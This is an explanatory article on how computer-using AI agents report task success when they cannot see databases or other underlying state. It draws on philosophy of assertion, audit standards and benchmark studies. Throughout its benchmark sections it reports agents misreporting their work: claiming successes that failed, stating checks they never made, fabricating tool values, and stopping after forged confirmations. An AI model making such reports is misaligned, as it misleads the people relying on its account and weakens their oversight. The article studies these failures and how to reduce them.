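# Honest reporting by AI agents about states they cannot observe

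## What an agent can see, and what it reports

A computer-using agent is an AI model that operates software for a person. It clicks, types, runs commands or calls other programs, then writes a short report of what it achieved, such as that a form was submitted, a file is in place or a website works. The report often covers things the agent never saw, because most of the software's state is out of view in databases, files and running services. This underlying state determines whether the task succeeded, but the agent can learn about it only through observation channels, such as a screenshot or a command's output, and every channel leaves something out.

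An employee asks an agent to change a customer's address. The agent opens the customer's page in a web browser, types the new address and clicks Save. The page displays "Saved", and the agent reports that it has updated the address. But the customer's next parcel will go to the address recorded in the company's database, and the agent has not looked at that record.

### The agent loop

The model operates the computer through a surrounding program, called a harness, which gives it the user's request and a set of tools and carries out whatever the model asks for. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for letting the company's Claude models operate a desktop, describes the cycle. The model requests an action, such as a screenshot, a click at certain coordinates or some typing. The harness performs the action and returns a result, which the model uses to choose its next action. Only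 screenshots and zoomed-in crops have to come back as images. For a click, the harness can return a short text such as "OK", which confirms that it delivered the click but doesn't show what the form did with the address.

The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting another action. Anthropic's sample code treats that reply as completion of the task, so a run can count as complete just because the model stopped. The basic loop does not compare the closing message with the database. Anthropic warns developers that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results", and suggests a prompt telling it to take a screenshot and judge the outcome after each step. OpenAI advises developers to check the saved result before reporting success. In one of its samples, a model fills in a form for a visitor badge, and ordinary code then reads the page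 and raises an error if the badge is missing.

### From the click to the record

When Save is clicked, code in the browser sends a request to a server, the server changes the database and sends back a reply, and the page displays a message. A mismatch between the message and the database record can arise at several of these steps.

An agent can take its screenshot too early. Many web applications update the screen before the server responds, so the user doesn't have to wait. The documentation of Next.js, a framework for building websites, explains how to do this, and React, a popular library for web interfaces, has a function called *useOptimistic* that shows a different state while a network request is under way. If the request then fails, React puts the earlier value back on the screen. An agent that takes its screenshot before then sees the new address, and perhaps "Saved" beside it, while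 the database still holds the old one.

The message can mislead even when it follows a real reply. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) traces a similar request, to change a database status from "pending" to "paid", as it passes from the agent through a connector to the server. Each component can work correctly and return success without anyone checking what the database now contains. In the address example, the server might have dropped a field it did not recognise, or changed the record of another customer with the same name.

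*LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a very similar case. In this benchmark, an agent builds a small application and then carries out the user's requests through it. One user asked the agent to set a record about a wetland sensor to medium priority. The interface acknowledged the update and showed the label "Normal". Separate reads of the saved record showed low priority after the change, after a refresh and after reopening, so the record had persisted but with the wrong value.

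That is a single case, but the display and the underlying service often disagreed in the benchmark, in both directions. Among episodes with checks on both, the display checks passed in 4,254, and the service checks failed in 1,351 of those, nearly a third. In another 2,305 episodes, the service checks passed but the display checks failed. The applications were freshly generated and many were poor, so these proportions should not carry over to an established customer database.

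### Observation channels and their gaps

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the design of an agent's observations determines what it can know and verify. Screenshots are the most widely available kind of observation. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, uses them as its main setting because every platform can supply them. A screenshot shows only what is on the display at one moment, so it omits the contents of unopened tabs and closed folders, and any saved record not visible in a window. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) formalizes this limit.

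An agent may also receive text. Page text contains the words on a web page, and the accessibility tree is a structured description of the elements on a screen, made for assistive software such as screen readers. With these, the agent doesn't have to recognise buttons in a picture, but it depends on the information developers filled in. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined a large collection of Android screens from 2024. Of the elements that needed a written description, mostly because they showed no text of their own, about 43% had none. For input controls such as text fields and switches, the figure was 73%, or 69% if the hint text inside an empty field counts as a name. These figures are upper bounds because the tree does not distinguish meaningful images from decorative ones. An agent that relies on such a tree could find two unnamed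 boxes on the customer's page and be unable to tell the billing address from the delivery address.

Agents that run commands or call other programs get tool output instead: printed text, often with a code that signals success or failure. A success code doesn't always mean that the command did what the user requested. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested commands that ask a question before they act, such as whether to confirm a deletion. Many harnesses close the input channel, so the program gets no answer, takes its default and exits. Of 156 such commands, 18 returned the success code without doing what the user had requested. One deletion command left every file in place. The researchers chose these commands because they ask questions, so the share of false success codes among ordinary commands is presumably much lower.

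Web services have the same weakness. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. Written with a comma, as the service expected, the size range produced 28,417 results. Written with a hyphen, it produced 160,884, exactly the number that came back with no size range at all. The server had discarded the condition and returned the standard web code for success both times. (Several of the researchers work for Monid, the company through whose platform they reached the services.)

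A database query comes closest to the underlying state, but it can still mislead. The query may address the wrong table or customer. It may also run too soon. AWS re:Post, a support site for Amazon's cloud services, explains that a default read from a DynamoDB database can miss a record that a successful write has just stored. An agent that queried the address at that moment would find the old one and might wrongly conclude that the update had failed. Waiting briefly or requesting a "strongly consistent" read solves the problem.

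No single channel is enough for every task, so some verifiers (the programs or models that judge whether an agent completed its task) combine several. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the recording of the run, the current interface, and stored data such as files and databases. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of older office and clinical software, compares database snapshots from before and after some of its tasks and accepts only the intended changes. In the address example, that comparison would also catch an agent that corrected the right customer's address but accidentally altered another customer's record.

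### Why the agent does not know

When an agent reports the address change without knowing whether it took effect, the reason matters, because the cure depends on it.

Often the agent already has the access it needs to check the result of its action before writing the report, but does not use it. Reopening the customer's page, for example, would normally load the address from the database. Engineers call this kind of check a read-back.

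Sometimes the agent checks its work, but in a view that cannot show whether the work succeeded. It takes a second screenshot of the open form, sees the new address in the box and concludes that the address was saved, though the screenshot shows only what the agent typed. The agent needs another view, because inspecting the form more carefully would not help. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) makes the same distinction for messages, treating text in the composing window as a draft and the view of sent messages as evidence about what went out.

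An agent can seem careless when it lacks the information it needs. Abrich built a wrapper that checks an agent's changes to stored data, and first reported that without it, after a crash partway through a batch of work, agents saved a record twice in 10 of 16 runs with one model and 11 of 16 with another. Those agents had received only the form controls and links, with no page text and no memory of what they had seen, so they often had no way to tell that the record already existed. When Abrich reran the test with page text and memory for every agent, there were no duplicates in 32 runs, and Abrich retracted the original finding. The setup, more than the models, had largely caused the duplicates, but the rerun restored text and memory together, so it does not separate their effects.

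In some cases the agent has no channel for observing the result. For example, its account may allow it to submit address changes but not to open customer records. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system for operating desktop software, notes that some applications give no reliable feedback after an action. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent-controlled coating machine that accepted a malformed command, then discarded it without logging it. The caller believed that a power supply was on when it had stayed off. The agent could read back the device's state, but the reading could be out of date and the connection could be missing without warning. Where no reading is available, an honest agent can only report what it did and say that it does not know the result.

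These situations can change even when the task stays the same. If the agent that couldn't see customer records were given permission to open them, it could check them, but it might still fail to do so.

### False, unsupported and dishonest reports

A completion claim is any statement or signal from an agent that a task is done. The claim is a false success if the underlying state shows that the task was not done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. In an honest failure, the agent also fails the task but admits it, for instance by explaining that it cannot make the change or by passing the customer to a person. False successes made up from 3% to about 76% of failed runs across Advani's settings.

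An agent's claim is false if it doesn't match the record, and unsupported if the agent's evidence doesn't justify it. A claim can be either one without the other. Suppose the form displays "Saved" before the server replies, and the agent reports success because of that message. If the update then goes through, the claim is true but unsupported. With the delayed database read, the claim that the update failed is false even though the agent has decent evidence for it.

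In a verification report, the agent states that it checked something and that it works. The report is false if the agent made no such check, if the check could not have shown the answer, or if the thing does not work. "I updated the address" is only a completion claim, but adding "and confirmed that it saved" makes it a verification report, which is false if the agent only looked at the form again. Abstention means reporting "not verified" instead of pass or fail. The verifier that Sun and colleagues built can abstain, and it treats the agent's completion message as a claim to investigate, never as sufficient proof.

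| What the agent did after clicking Save | What it reports | Address in the database | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a "Saved" message that came before the server's reply | "I updated the address." | Old | False success |
| Saw the same message | "I updated the address." | New | Unsupported claim, though true |
| Looked again at the open form | "I confirmed that the new address saved." | Old or new | False verification report |
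| Saw an error and could not fix it | "I could not update the address." | Old | Honest failure |
| Saw the "Saved" message and could not open the record | "I clicked Save. Not verified." | Old or new | Abstention |

None of these terms implies a lie. To lie, a speaker must believe a statement is false and intend someone else to accept it, and comparing reports with databases reveals neither belief nor intent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) uses a stronger word, "dishonesty", for agents that give values their tools never returned. The rate of this behaviour was zero when the tool returned an explicit error, and reached 45.3% when the tool returned "ok" with missing or unusable data. Because the rate depends so heavily on the status code, the agents seem more likely to be filling a gap that nobody flagged than acting on a settled wish to deceive, though the rates alone cannot settle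 the question.

The motive behind a false report makes little difference to the employee who relies on it. False verification reports are especially troublesome because someone who reads that the agent has confirmed the address has little reason to open the record. One remedy is to give agents better channels for observation and have them look before they report. This takes time and requires access, and a poorly chosen check can also create false confidence. The other remedy is to have agents write "not verified" when their evidence is insufficient, which leaves more checking to people. Abrich points out that a verifier that abstains on every task avoids passing failures as successes but is useless because it never confirms a success. Does better observation or better-judged abstention do more to reduce false verification reports?

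## What a partial view entitles an agent to say

Either remedy needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. Without one, an agent cannot decide when to stop checking, or whether reporting "not verified" is prudent or needless. Philosophers have long disputed how much evidence a person needs before stating something as fact, and some professions have written rules that settle the question for their own work.

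### How much evidence an assertion needs

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in a conversation should try to make true contributions, and he drew two rules from this. The first is not to say what you believe to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes the second as "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." An agent that reports a successful save without checking can obey the first rule and still break the second. Grice left open how much evidence is adequate, and much of the later argument is about that.

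Timothy Williamson proposed a demanding standard called the knowledge norm, under which a speaker may assert something only if they know it. He compared asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to give it. Part of the case for this norm comes from ordinary conversation. If an agent reports "I updated the address," an employee can fairly ask how it knows, even though the agent never said that it knew. If the agent answers that it only thinks so, it has replaced its original claim with a weaker one.

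The norm also explains why, as G. E. Moore noticed, "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. "I updated the address, but I don't know whether it changed" has the same fault. To fix an overconfident report, an agent therefore has to narrow the claim itself to something it has evidence for, such as "I clicked Save", rather than just add a disclaimer at the end.

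Many people think it wrong to state flatly, before a lottery draw, that a particular ticket will lose, however unlikely it is to win. Williamson's explanation is that nobody knows it will lose. An agent that has looked at nothing since clicking Save is in a similar position. Even if 99% of saves in that application succeed, the agent has learned nothing about whether this one did.

Many philosophers find the knowledge norm too strict. In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, Kvanvig defends a weaker norm that requires only a justified belief, even if it turns out to be false. Jennifer Lackey doesn't require belief, only that it would be reasonable for the speaker to believe the statement. She was thinking of people who recognise that the evidence for a claim is strong but, for other reasons, can't bring themselves to believe it. Her version is convenient for software agents because people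 disagree about whether a language model believes anything, but they can check a log to see what evidence it received.

These standards diverge when a report is true by luck. Suppose the agent has read in the application's manual that the page displays "Saved" whenever anyone clicks the button, whatever the server does. The agent sees the message and reports "I updated the address", and the server happens to accept the change. The report satisfies the truth norm that Matthew Weiner defends, which requires only that a statement be true. It fails the other standards. The agent had neither knowledge nor a justified belief, because the message was worthless as evidence and the agent had been told so.

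Now suppose a more careful agent reopens the customer's page and finds the new address there. The agent doesn't know that the browser has displayed a copy from memory instead of fetching the record. The database does hold the new address, but the page would have looked the same even if the save had failed. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. The careful agent's report is proper under Kvanvig's norm but improper under Williamson's. Williamson would excuse the agent because it reasonably thought it knew. Critics, including Lackey and Kvanvig, object that this reply multiplies the senses in which an assertion can be proper.

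That dispute matters less to the agent than to whoever grades its reports. While writing, the careful agent cannot tell its situation from an ordinary successful read-back, so it would write the same sentence whether the rule was "say only what you know" or "say only what your evidence justifies". But a grader who only compares reports with the database is applying the truth norm, perhaps unintentionally, and will give the careless agent full marks. To catch the careless report, the grader must also check what the agent saw.

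The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes other accounts, on which an assertion requires knowledge in some contexts and only justified belief in others. On Sanford Goldberg's version, the standard depends partly on what the people involved can reasonably take each other to need. An employee about to post a passport to the new address needs a better-supported report than an employee tidying up a test database. Mikkel Gerken's version requires the speaker to be able to give reasons, and how good those reasons must be depends on the context.

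Gerken's requirement seems the most useful one for agents. An agent that reports "I reopened the record and it shows the new address" gives its reason along with the claim, so a reader with higher standards than the agent expected can see what is missing.

### Verdicts for missing evidence

Engineers who test telecommunications equipment often have to report on a test that went wrong before it reached the behavior they wanted to check. For example, a tester wants to check that a phone ends a call correctly, but the network never connects the call, so the phone has neither passed nor failed.

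TTCN-3, a testing language maintained by the European standards body ETSI, has the verdict "inconc", short for inconclusive, for a test that can't establish a pass or a fail, such as when a tester's call never connects. The other verdicts are "pass", "fail", "none" for a test that has not yet reached a judgement, and "error" for a fault in the test system itself. An agent that can't open a customer's record because a login page blocks it is in the same position as the tester whose call never connected.

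TTCN-3 also combines verdicts so that the overall verdict can only get worse. An inconclusive result replaces a pass, and a failure replaces either. Under this rule, if an agent changes five addresses and confirms four, the batch is inconclusive. The rule fits less well when the evidence about a single record improves. An agent that signs in again, opens the record and finds the new address should drop its earlier doubt. A tester can allow for this by setting the verdict only after the last observation.

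Auditors have a similar problem with a company's accounts. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor issues an adverse opinion when there is enough evidence to show that the accounts are seriously wrong throughout. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence, and any undetected errors could be both large enough to matter and widespread, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor expresses no opinion on the accounts. Similarly, an agent that writes "I could not update the address" is reporting a known failure, while "Not verified" means the agent does not know whether the update succeeded.

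When missing evidence affects only a limited part of the accounts, an auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. Similarly, an agent that changed forty addresses but couldn't open two of the records to check them would confirm thirty-eight changes and name the other two.

An auditor can't disclaim an opinion just because one procedure was impossible. If other procedures can supply the evidence, the auditor has to use them, and if the company's managers blocked a procedure, the auditor must ask them to allow it. The report must also give the reason for the disclaimer. Applied to agents, these rules would make "not verified" a last resort. An agent without permission to open the record would first try another route, such as the customer list, or ask for access. If that failed, it would state what it could not see and why.

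An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because readers might take it as reassurance about the rest. This rule does not suit agents, because their tasks usually divide into separate records or files, and an item-by-item report is more useful to the user than a single verdict on everything.

### What developers tell their models to do

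Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to acknowledge when it doesn't know something. It also lists honesty about what one did and did not do, one's confidence in the conclusions, and one's mistakes among the marks of good professional work. Honesty is not one of the constitution's absolute constraints, but Anthropic describes it as close to one. An agent that writes "I confirmed that the new address saved" after only looking again at the open form breaks the standard of honesty, even if the save worked.

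OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its October 2025 version tells models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions" (OpenAI, 2025). A model that lacks confidence in an answer should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. Using a tool amounts to better observation, and explaining that it can't answer confidently amounts to abstention.

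The Model Spec's definition of lying covers intentional falsehoods and deliberate omissions, but not sincere mistakes. An agent that mistakenly reports that an address was saved breaks a separate rule, that factual claims should be correct. Together, the two rules resemble Grice's, which require truth and adequate grounds.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is of limited help to an agent with a partial view, which must decide whether to say "I updated the address" before it knows whether that would be the best outcome or the worst. The ranking also doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another, and whether a confident claim is worth the risk depends on how much harm a false report would do.

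In a similar example from OpenAI, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI marks both a confident guess of ibuprofen and a bare "I can't answer that" as violations. In the approved reply, the assistant says the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine. In the address case, the agent could similarly say, "I couldn't open the saved record. Could you check it, or give me access?"

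In the 2025 text, only an explicit instruction can override the rule against misleading people, but context alone can override the guideline on expressing uncertainty. A developer who asks for one-word status reports might therefore remove the hedges without considering the effect. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 18, 2026 update to the text that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company describes the text as partly a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

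OpenAI's *Codex system card*, a safety document for the company's coding agent, lists false claims of completed work among four risks specific to the product. The instructions that companies give such agents are harder to confirm, because many circulate as copies captured by outsiders. A third-party copy of a Codex prompt, on the site Tech Dev Notes, includes the instruction to "add verify steps if you couldn't do something", which leaves the unfinished check to the user.

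CodeDocs Vault's *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)* reproduces, also unofficially, what it presents as the prompt text of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt tells the agent to verify that its work functions before reporting it complete, by running the test or script and checking the output. If it can't, because no test exists or the code won't run, it should "say so explicitly rather than claiming success". The site lists these lines under "Ant-only additions", which seems to mean that only Anthropic's staff received them.

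According to the same site, a programmer commented beside the reporting instruction that it was a mitigation for false claims, and gave their rate as 29–30% for one model version and 16.7% for an earlier one. The comment doesn't define a false claim or include the number of reports Anthropic examined, so the figures show little except that someone was measuring the rate.

Under the captured prompt, an agent should also state the result plainly when a check has passed, without needless disclaimers or repeated checks: "The goal is an accurate report, not a defensive one." A model that marked everything "not verified" would violate this instruction, as would one that always claimed success.

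The two official documents, Anthropic's constitution and the Model Spec, refer to confidence, which outsiders cannot observe directly. The Claude Code instruction makes the agent examine whether it ran a check, and anyone can compare its answer with the log. But the instruction does not specify which checks are good enough, so an agent could follow "check the output" to the letter by taking another screenshot of the open form.

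### What a single screenshot can add

Abrich addresses the screenshot case mathematically. The argument uses three quantities. Y records whether the underlying state meets the task's goal, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. S is the visible state of the interface, meaning the fields, labels and messages on the current screen. O is the screenshot, the actual pixels. According to the proposition, if the fact that decides Y is off-screen, O and Y are independent once S is given:

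I(Y; O | S) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the address example, someone who already knows that the form contains the new address and that the page displays "Saved" learns nothing more from the pixels about whether the address was saved. A sharper picture or a better vision model won't help, because neither shows what is in the database.

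A limit on verifiers follows. For any program that looks at one screenshot and answers pass or fail,

Pr(pass and Y = 0 | S) = Pr(pass | S) × Pr(Y = 0 | S)

Suppose that when the screen shows "Saved", the save has failed 7% of the time. A verifier that passes every such screen is wrong on 7% of them. A pickier verifier that passes only half of them, on the strength of some detail in the pixels, is wrong on 3.5%. It makes fewer errors only because it passes fewer screens, and 7% of its passes are still false. The only way for it to avoid silent errors on these screens is to pass none of them. (Abrich's silent error rate is the share of all tasks that a verifier reports as verified although they failed or broke a rule.)

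To do better, the verifier needs information about Y beyond what S supplies. It must get this through what Abrich calls an inspection channel, such as reopening or querying the saved record. The extra information is necessary but doesn't guarantee zero errors, because a read-back that is occasionally wrong can provide plenty of information and still miss some failures.

Abrich's proof takes the independence of O and Y as its premise, so the result is only as reliable in a given application as that premise. If S includes everything legible on the screen, the screenshot is a picture of S, and the premise is close to true by definition. If S covers only the form's fields and their contents, the premise can easily fail, because the screenshot might also show evidence about something off the screen, such as a spinner that is still turning, a "last modified" time, or a count beside a closed folder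 that has just gone up by one.

The proof includes a second condition that the proposition leaves out: there must be some chance of failure given what the screen shows. There usually is, but a page might display a reference number that the database issues only after storing the change. If the interface never shows such a number otherwise, a screenshot of it could justify a pass without further inspection.

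The paper's introduction states the result more strongly, saying that a screenshot of the active pane carries zero mutual information with off-screen state. The proposition doesn't establish this, because it concerns only what the pixels add once the visible state is known, and the visible state can itself be informative. If "Saved" appears more often after successful saves than after failed ones, a screenshot of the message is evidence about the off-screen database. Abrich, whose company sells services built on the software under test, also reports experiments in which a judge limited to one frame did barely better than chance. These results fit the proposition, but they don't show that every application's messages are so uninformative.

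So an agent with only a screenshot can still justifiably say that the save probably worked. The probability depends on how the software usually behaves, as a small calculation shows.

### From the message to the record

In an invented example, 800 of every 1,000 saves to the customer database succeed and 200 fail. The "Saved" message appears after 99% of the successful saves, and also after 30% of the failed ones because the page sometimes displays it too early.

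The message therefore appears 852 times, after 792 successes and 60 failures. When the agent sees it, the probability that the database holds the new address rises from 0.80 to 792/852, or about 0.93. The initial uncertainty about whether a save worked is 0.72 bits, and checking for the message removes 0.36 bits on average, or half, even though the screen doesn't show the record.

The agent now reopens the record. Suppose the record shows the new address after 99% of successful saves and, because of an occasional stale page or a mix-up between customers, after 1% of failed ones. The new address would then appear in about 784 of the 792 successes and, on average, in fewer than one of the 60 failures. If the agent sees the new address, the probability that the save succeeded is about 0.999.

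The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same results and is easier to reuse. The agent multiplies the odds of success by how many times more likely the observation is after a success than after a failure. The odds start at 4 to 1. The message is 3.3 times more likely after a success, which raises the odds to 13.2 to 1. The new address in the read-back is 99 times more likely, which raises them to about 1,307 to 1. Looking at the open form again leaves the odds unchanged, because the form shows what the agent typed whether or not the save worked.

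| What the agent has observed | Probability that the database holds the new address | Report that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing since clicking Save | 0.80 | "I entered the new address and clicked Save. I have not checked whether it saved." |
| No "Saved" message | 0.05 | "I clicked Save, but no confirmation appeared. The change probably did not go through." |
| The "Saved" message | 0.93 | "I clicked Save and the page displayed 'Saved', so the address has probably changed. I have not opened the saved record." |
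| The message, then the new address in the reopened record | 0.999 | "I updated the address. I reopened the record and it shows the new one." |
| The message, then the old address in the reopened record | 0.12 | "The page displayed 'Saved', but the record still showed the old address when I reopened it. The change has probably not gone through." |

The reports use "probably" instead of a percentage, as OpenAI's 2025 text recommends by default. A figure such as 93% would suggest that somebody had measured it. An agent that has seen only the "Saved" message may call success likely but shouldn't say that it confirmed anything. If it reported plain success every time it saw "Saved", 60 of the 1,000 saves would end in a false report of success. If it waited for the read-back to show the new address, fewer than one would. But about eight of the successful saves with a "Saved" message would then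 get a doubtful report, because the read-back showed the old address.

The final row is a reason to check again before reporting failure. A 12% chance that the save worked is too high to ignore if the agent's next step would be to submit the change again, and in many systems a second read after a short wait would show whether the save worked.

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the message and the read-back go wrong independently, which may not be true. If the browser fills the reopened page from the same local copy that produced the early "Saved", the read-back will show the new address after all 60 misleading messages, and the probability stays at 0.93. If this happens in only six of those 60 cases, the probability is about 0.992. About eight in a thousand confirmed reports are then false, roughly eleven times the share in the independent case. An agent should therefore prefer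 a read-back that shares as little as possible with the original screen, such as a fresh session or a direct query.

The starting rate also matters, much more for the message than for the read-back. If only half of an application's saves succeed, the message raises the probability of success to 0.77, while the message and read-back together raise it to 0.997. If 99% succeed, the message alone raises it to 0.997, but the success rate already justified 0.99 before the agent looked at anything, as with the lottery ticket. An agent new to an application rarely knows these rates, but an employee who uses it every day may have a fair idea of them. A report that states which screen the agent saw and whether it opened the record lets the employee apply that experience.

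## False completion claims in benchmark runs

Researchers who run a benchmark host the software themselves, so they can compare an agent's closing message with the final state of every record. They can repeat this thousands of times and count how often the two disagree. In ordinary use, an employee who reads "I updated the address" usually doesn't know what the database held at that moment.

Reported rates of false completion claims range from 3% to 94%, partly because the studies divide by different totals. A developer may want to know what share of an agent's failures it reports as successes, while an employee reading the agent's report needs to know what share of its completion claims are false. An agent that rarely fails but always claims success when it does would score very badly on the first measure and fairly well on the second.

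### Customer-service runs

Advani counted such disagreements on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent works for an airline, a shop or a phone company and another AI model plays the customer. The agent uses tools to look up bookings, change orders and issue refunds, and the benchmark then checks whether the final state matches what the task required. Advani took 9,876 completed runs from the public leaderboard, by eight models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

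The agents failed 1,730 of those runs. To sort the failures, Advani searched each closing message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion. "I cannot", "shall I proceed" and any mention of a transfer to a person counted as admissions of failure. Advani classed a run as a false success if its message contained only claims, an honest failure if it contained only admissions, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

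| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success (share of failures) | Honest failure (share of failures) | Ambiguous (share of failures) | False success (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

When an airline or retail agent failed, it claimed success nearly half the time. These agents failed only about a fifth of their runs, so about one run in ten ended in a false claim of success. Advani did not classify the messages from successful runs. If all of those runs ended with a completion claim, about 11% or 12% of the completion claims in the two domains were false. The share would be higher if some did not.

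Searching for phrases is crude and would count "Your request has been declined" as a claim of completion. People who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the label in 91.5% of cases, although this sample left out the ambiguous runs. A harder problem is that the search does not establish which part of the final state a message is about. The benchmark fails a run if any required part is wrong, so an agent that cancelled a booking but forgot the refund could get the same label as an agent that claimed a cancellation it never made. The people who checked the labels saw the whole run, so they may have caught some of these cases.

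GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, Anthropic's two models in 30–35%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out long chains of reasoning before it acts. In Advani's reading of the false successes, it mostly used this reasoning to explain why the request should have worked and did not check whether it had.

Advani also analysed runs on AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The models were from 2024, the generation of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

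On AppWorld, two of the four agent programs recorded "success" every time they finished, 2,602 times in all, regardless of the outcome. Advani excluded them because a signal that never varies carries no information. A developer who counted those signals as false claims would be measuring the surrounding program more than the model's judgement.

### The telecom exception

In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer operates their own phone and can check whether the service works. If an agent announces a repair too early, the customer may immediately tell it that the phone still has no connection. If that explains the 3%, better observation is a promising remedy, because a second party who could see the result would have prevented most false successes.

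The evidence for this is thin. The 3% amounts to 15 runs, and telecom is the only domain of this type in tau2-bench, so some other feature of telecom could be responsible. One possibility is that 20 of the telecom tasks require the agent to transfer the customer to a person, as Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) note in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. Advani's method treats a mention of a transfer as an admission of failure, so a failed run that ends with such a mention cannot count as a false success. Advani presents the effect of the second observer as a hypothesis for others to test.

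Wang and colleagues describe a telecom run with no simulated customer. The task required a connection of at least 200 megabits per second, but the agent measured 27.5 and still signalled that it was done. A customer with a slow phone might have objected, which fits Advani's hypothesis. But the agent had already measured the speed itself, so the customer would have been making up for something other than a lack of evidence.

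### AI judges that read the transcript

A company that cannot check every record may ask another AI model to read the agent's transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, each with five different prompts, on the customer-service runs.

The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A judge that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

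The best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts from which Advani had removed the agent's closing message. Sonnet reached 0.63 when it was also given the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent itself had not seen. The newest of the five judges dates from 2025 and others from 2024, so a strong current model might do better.

The judge models were supposed to catch false claims that would mislead a customer, but they seem to have relied on the agents' tone. Three of them rated runs that ended with a confident claim as more complete than runs that ended with an admission, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the real outcome.

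A much simpler program, trained to recognise the words and word pairs typical of false successes, reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a company had people review a tenth of its runs, this program would send them 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the program's alarms would be false, and its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. The program learns how agents in one business phrase things and does not check the record.

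### Forged confirmations

All of these runs used unaltered environments, so they cannot show what would raise or lower the rate. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered the environment in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They built working imitations of seven websites, including an email service, a shop and a stock-trading site, and wrote 519 tasks. Each agent attempted each task twice, once on the ordinary site and once on a version with a fault, such as near-identical products, a slow network or a false confirmation. Both attempts had the same instruction and success test, and every task could still be completed despite the fault.

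The false confirmation reproduces the "Saved" problem. When the agent clicks the button, the browser sends its request, but a component in front of the server blocks it and returns a forged reply with the standard success code and what looks like a saved record. In some versions the reply also contains the text "Saved.", which the page displays in a green banner. The database has not changed, so an agent that reopens the record will find the old value. After a set number of requests, the component lets later ones through, so the agent can save again.

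Of the six agents that received the page as text, four ended 99–100% of their runs on the altered sites with a completion action, the command that declares a run finished, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, declared completion in only about 65% of theirs, but their declarations were no more reliable, since 55% and 58% of those runs had failed.

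Those percentages overstate the rate of false claims. The final message an agent sends with the completion action can admit failure. In some failed runs, the agent also made every required change but added an unwanted one, such as marking an extra email as read. Yin and colleagues sorted 1,841 failed runs by the six agents. In 75%, the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing. In 62%, its last piece of reasoning also contained a word such as "saved", "submitted" or "done". This figure is closer to the rate of false success, although the word search would also match "not done".

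The faults did not cause all the failures either, since the same agents failed 28–67% of the tasks on the ordinary sites. The faults lowered their pass rates by 22.9 percentage points on average. Yin and colleagues also report that agents failed, on average, 49.4% of the tasks they had solved on the ordinary site. The drop in pass rate is the better estimate of the damage, because some of the 49.4% must be chance. An agent that solves a task once can fail it on a second attempt with nothing changed.

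The forged reply was the most damaging of the common faults. It appeared in 504 of the six agents' 3,114 altered runs, and 70% of those 504 failed. In a smaller test of three agents, the researchers varied the number of forged replies from zero to three, and every agent's pass rate fell with each added reply. This is good evidence that forged replies cause failures, which a count of ordinary runs cannot provide.

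In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, received the forged reply and, at its fifth step, declared the run finished without opening the order to check its status. It completed the same task on the ordinary site.

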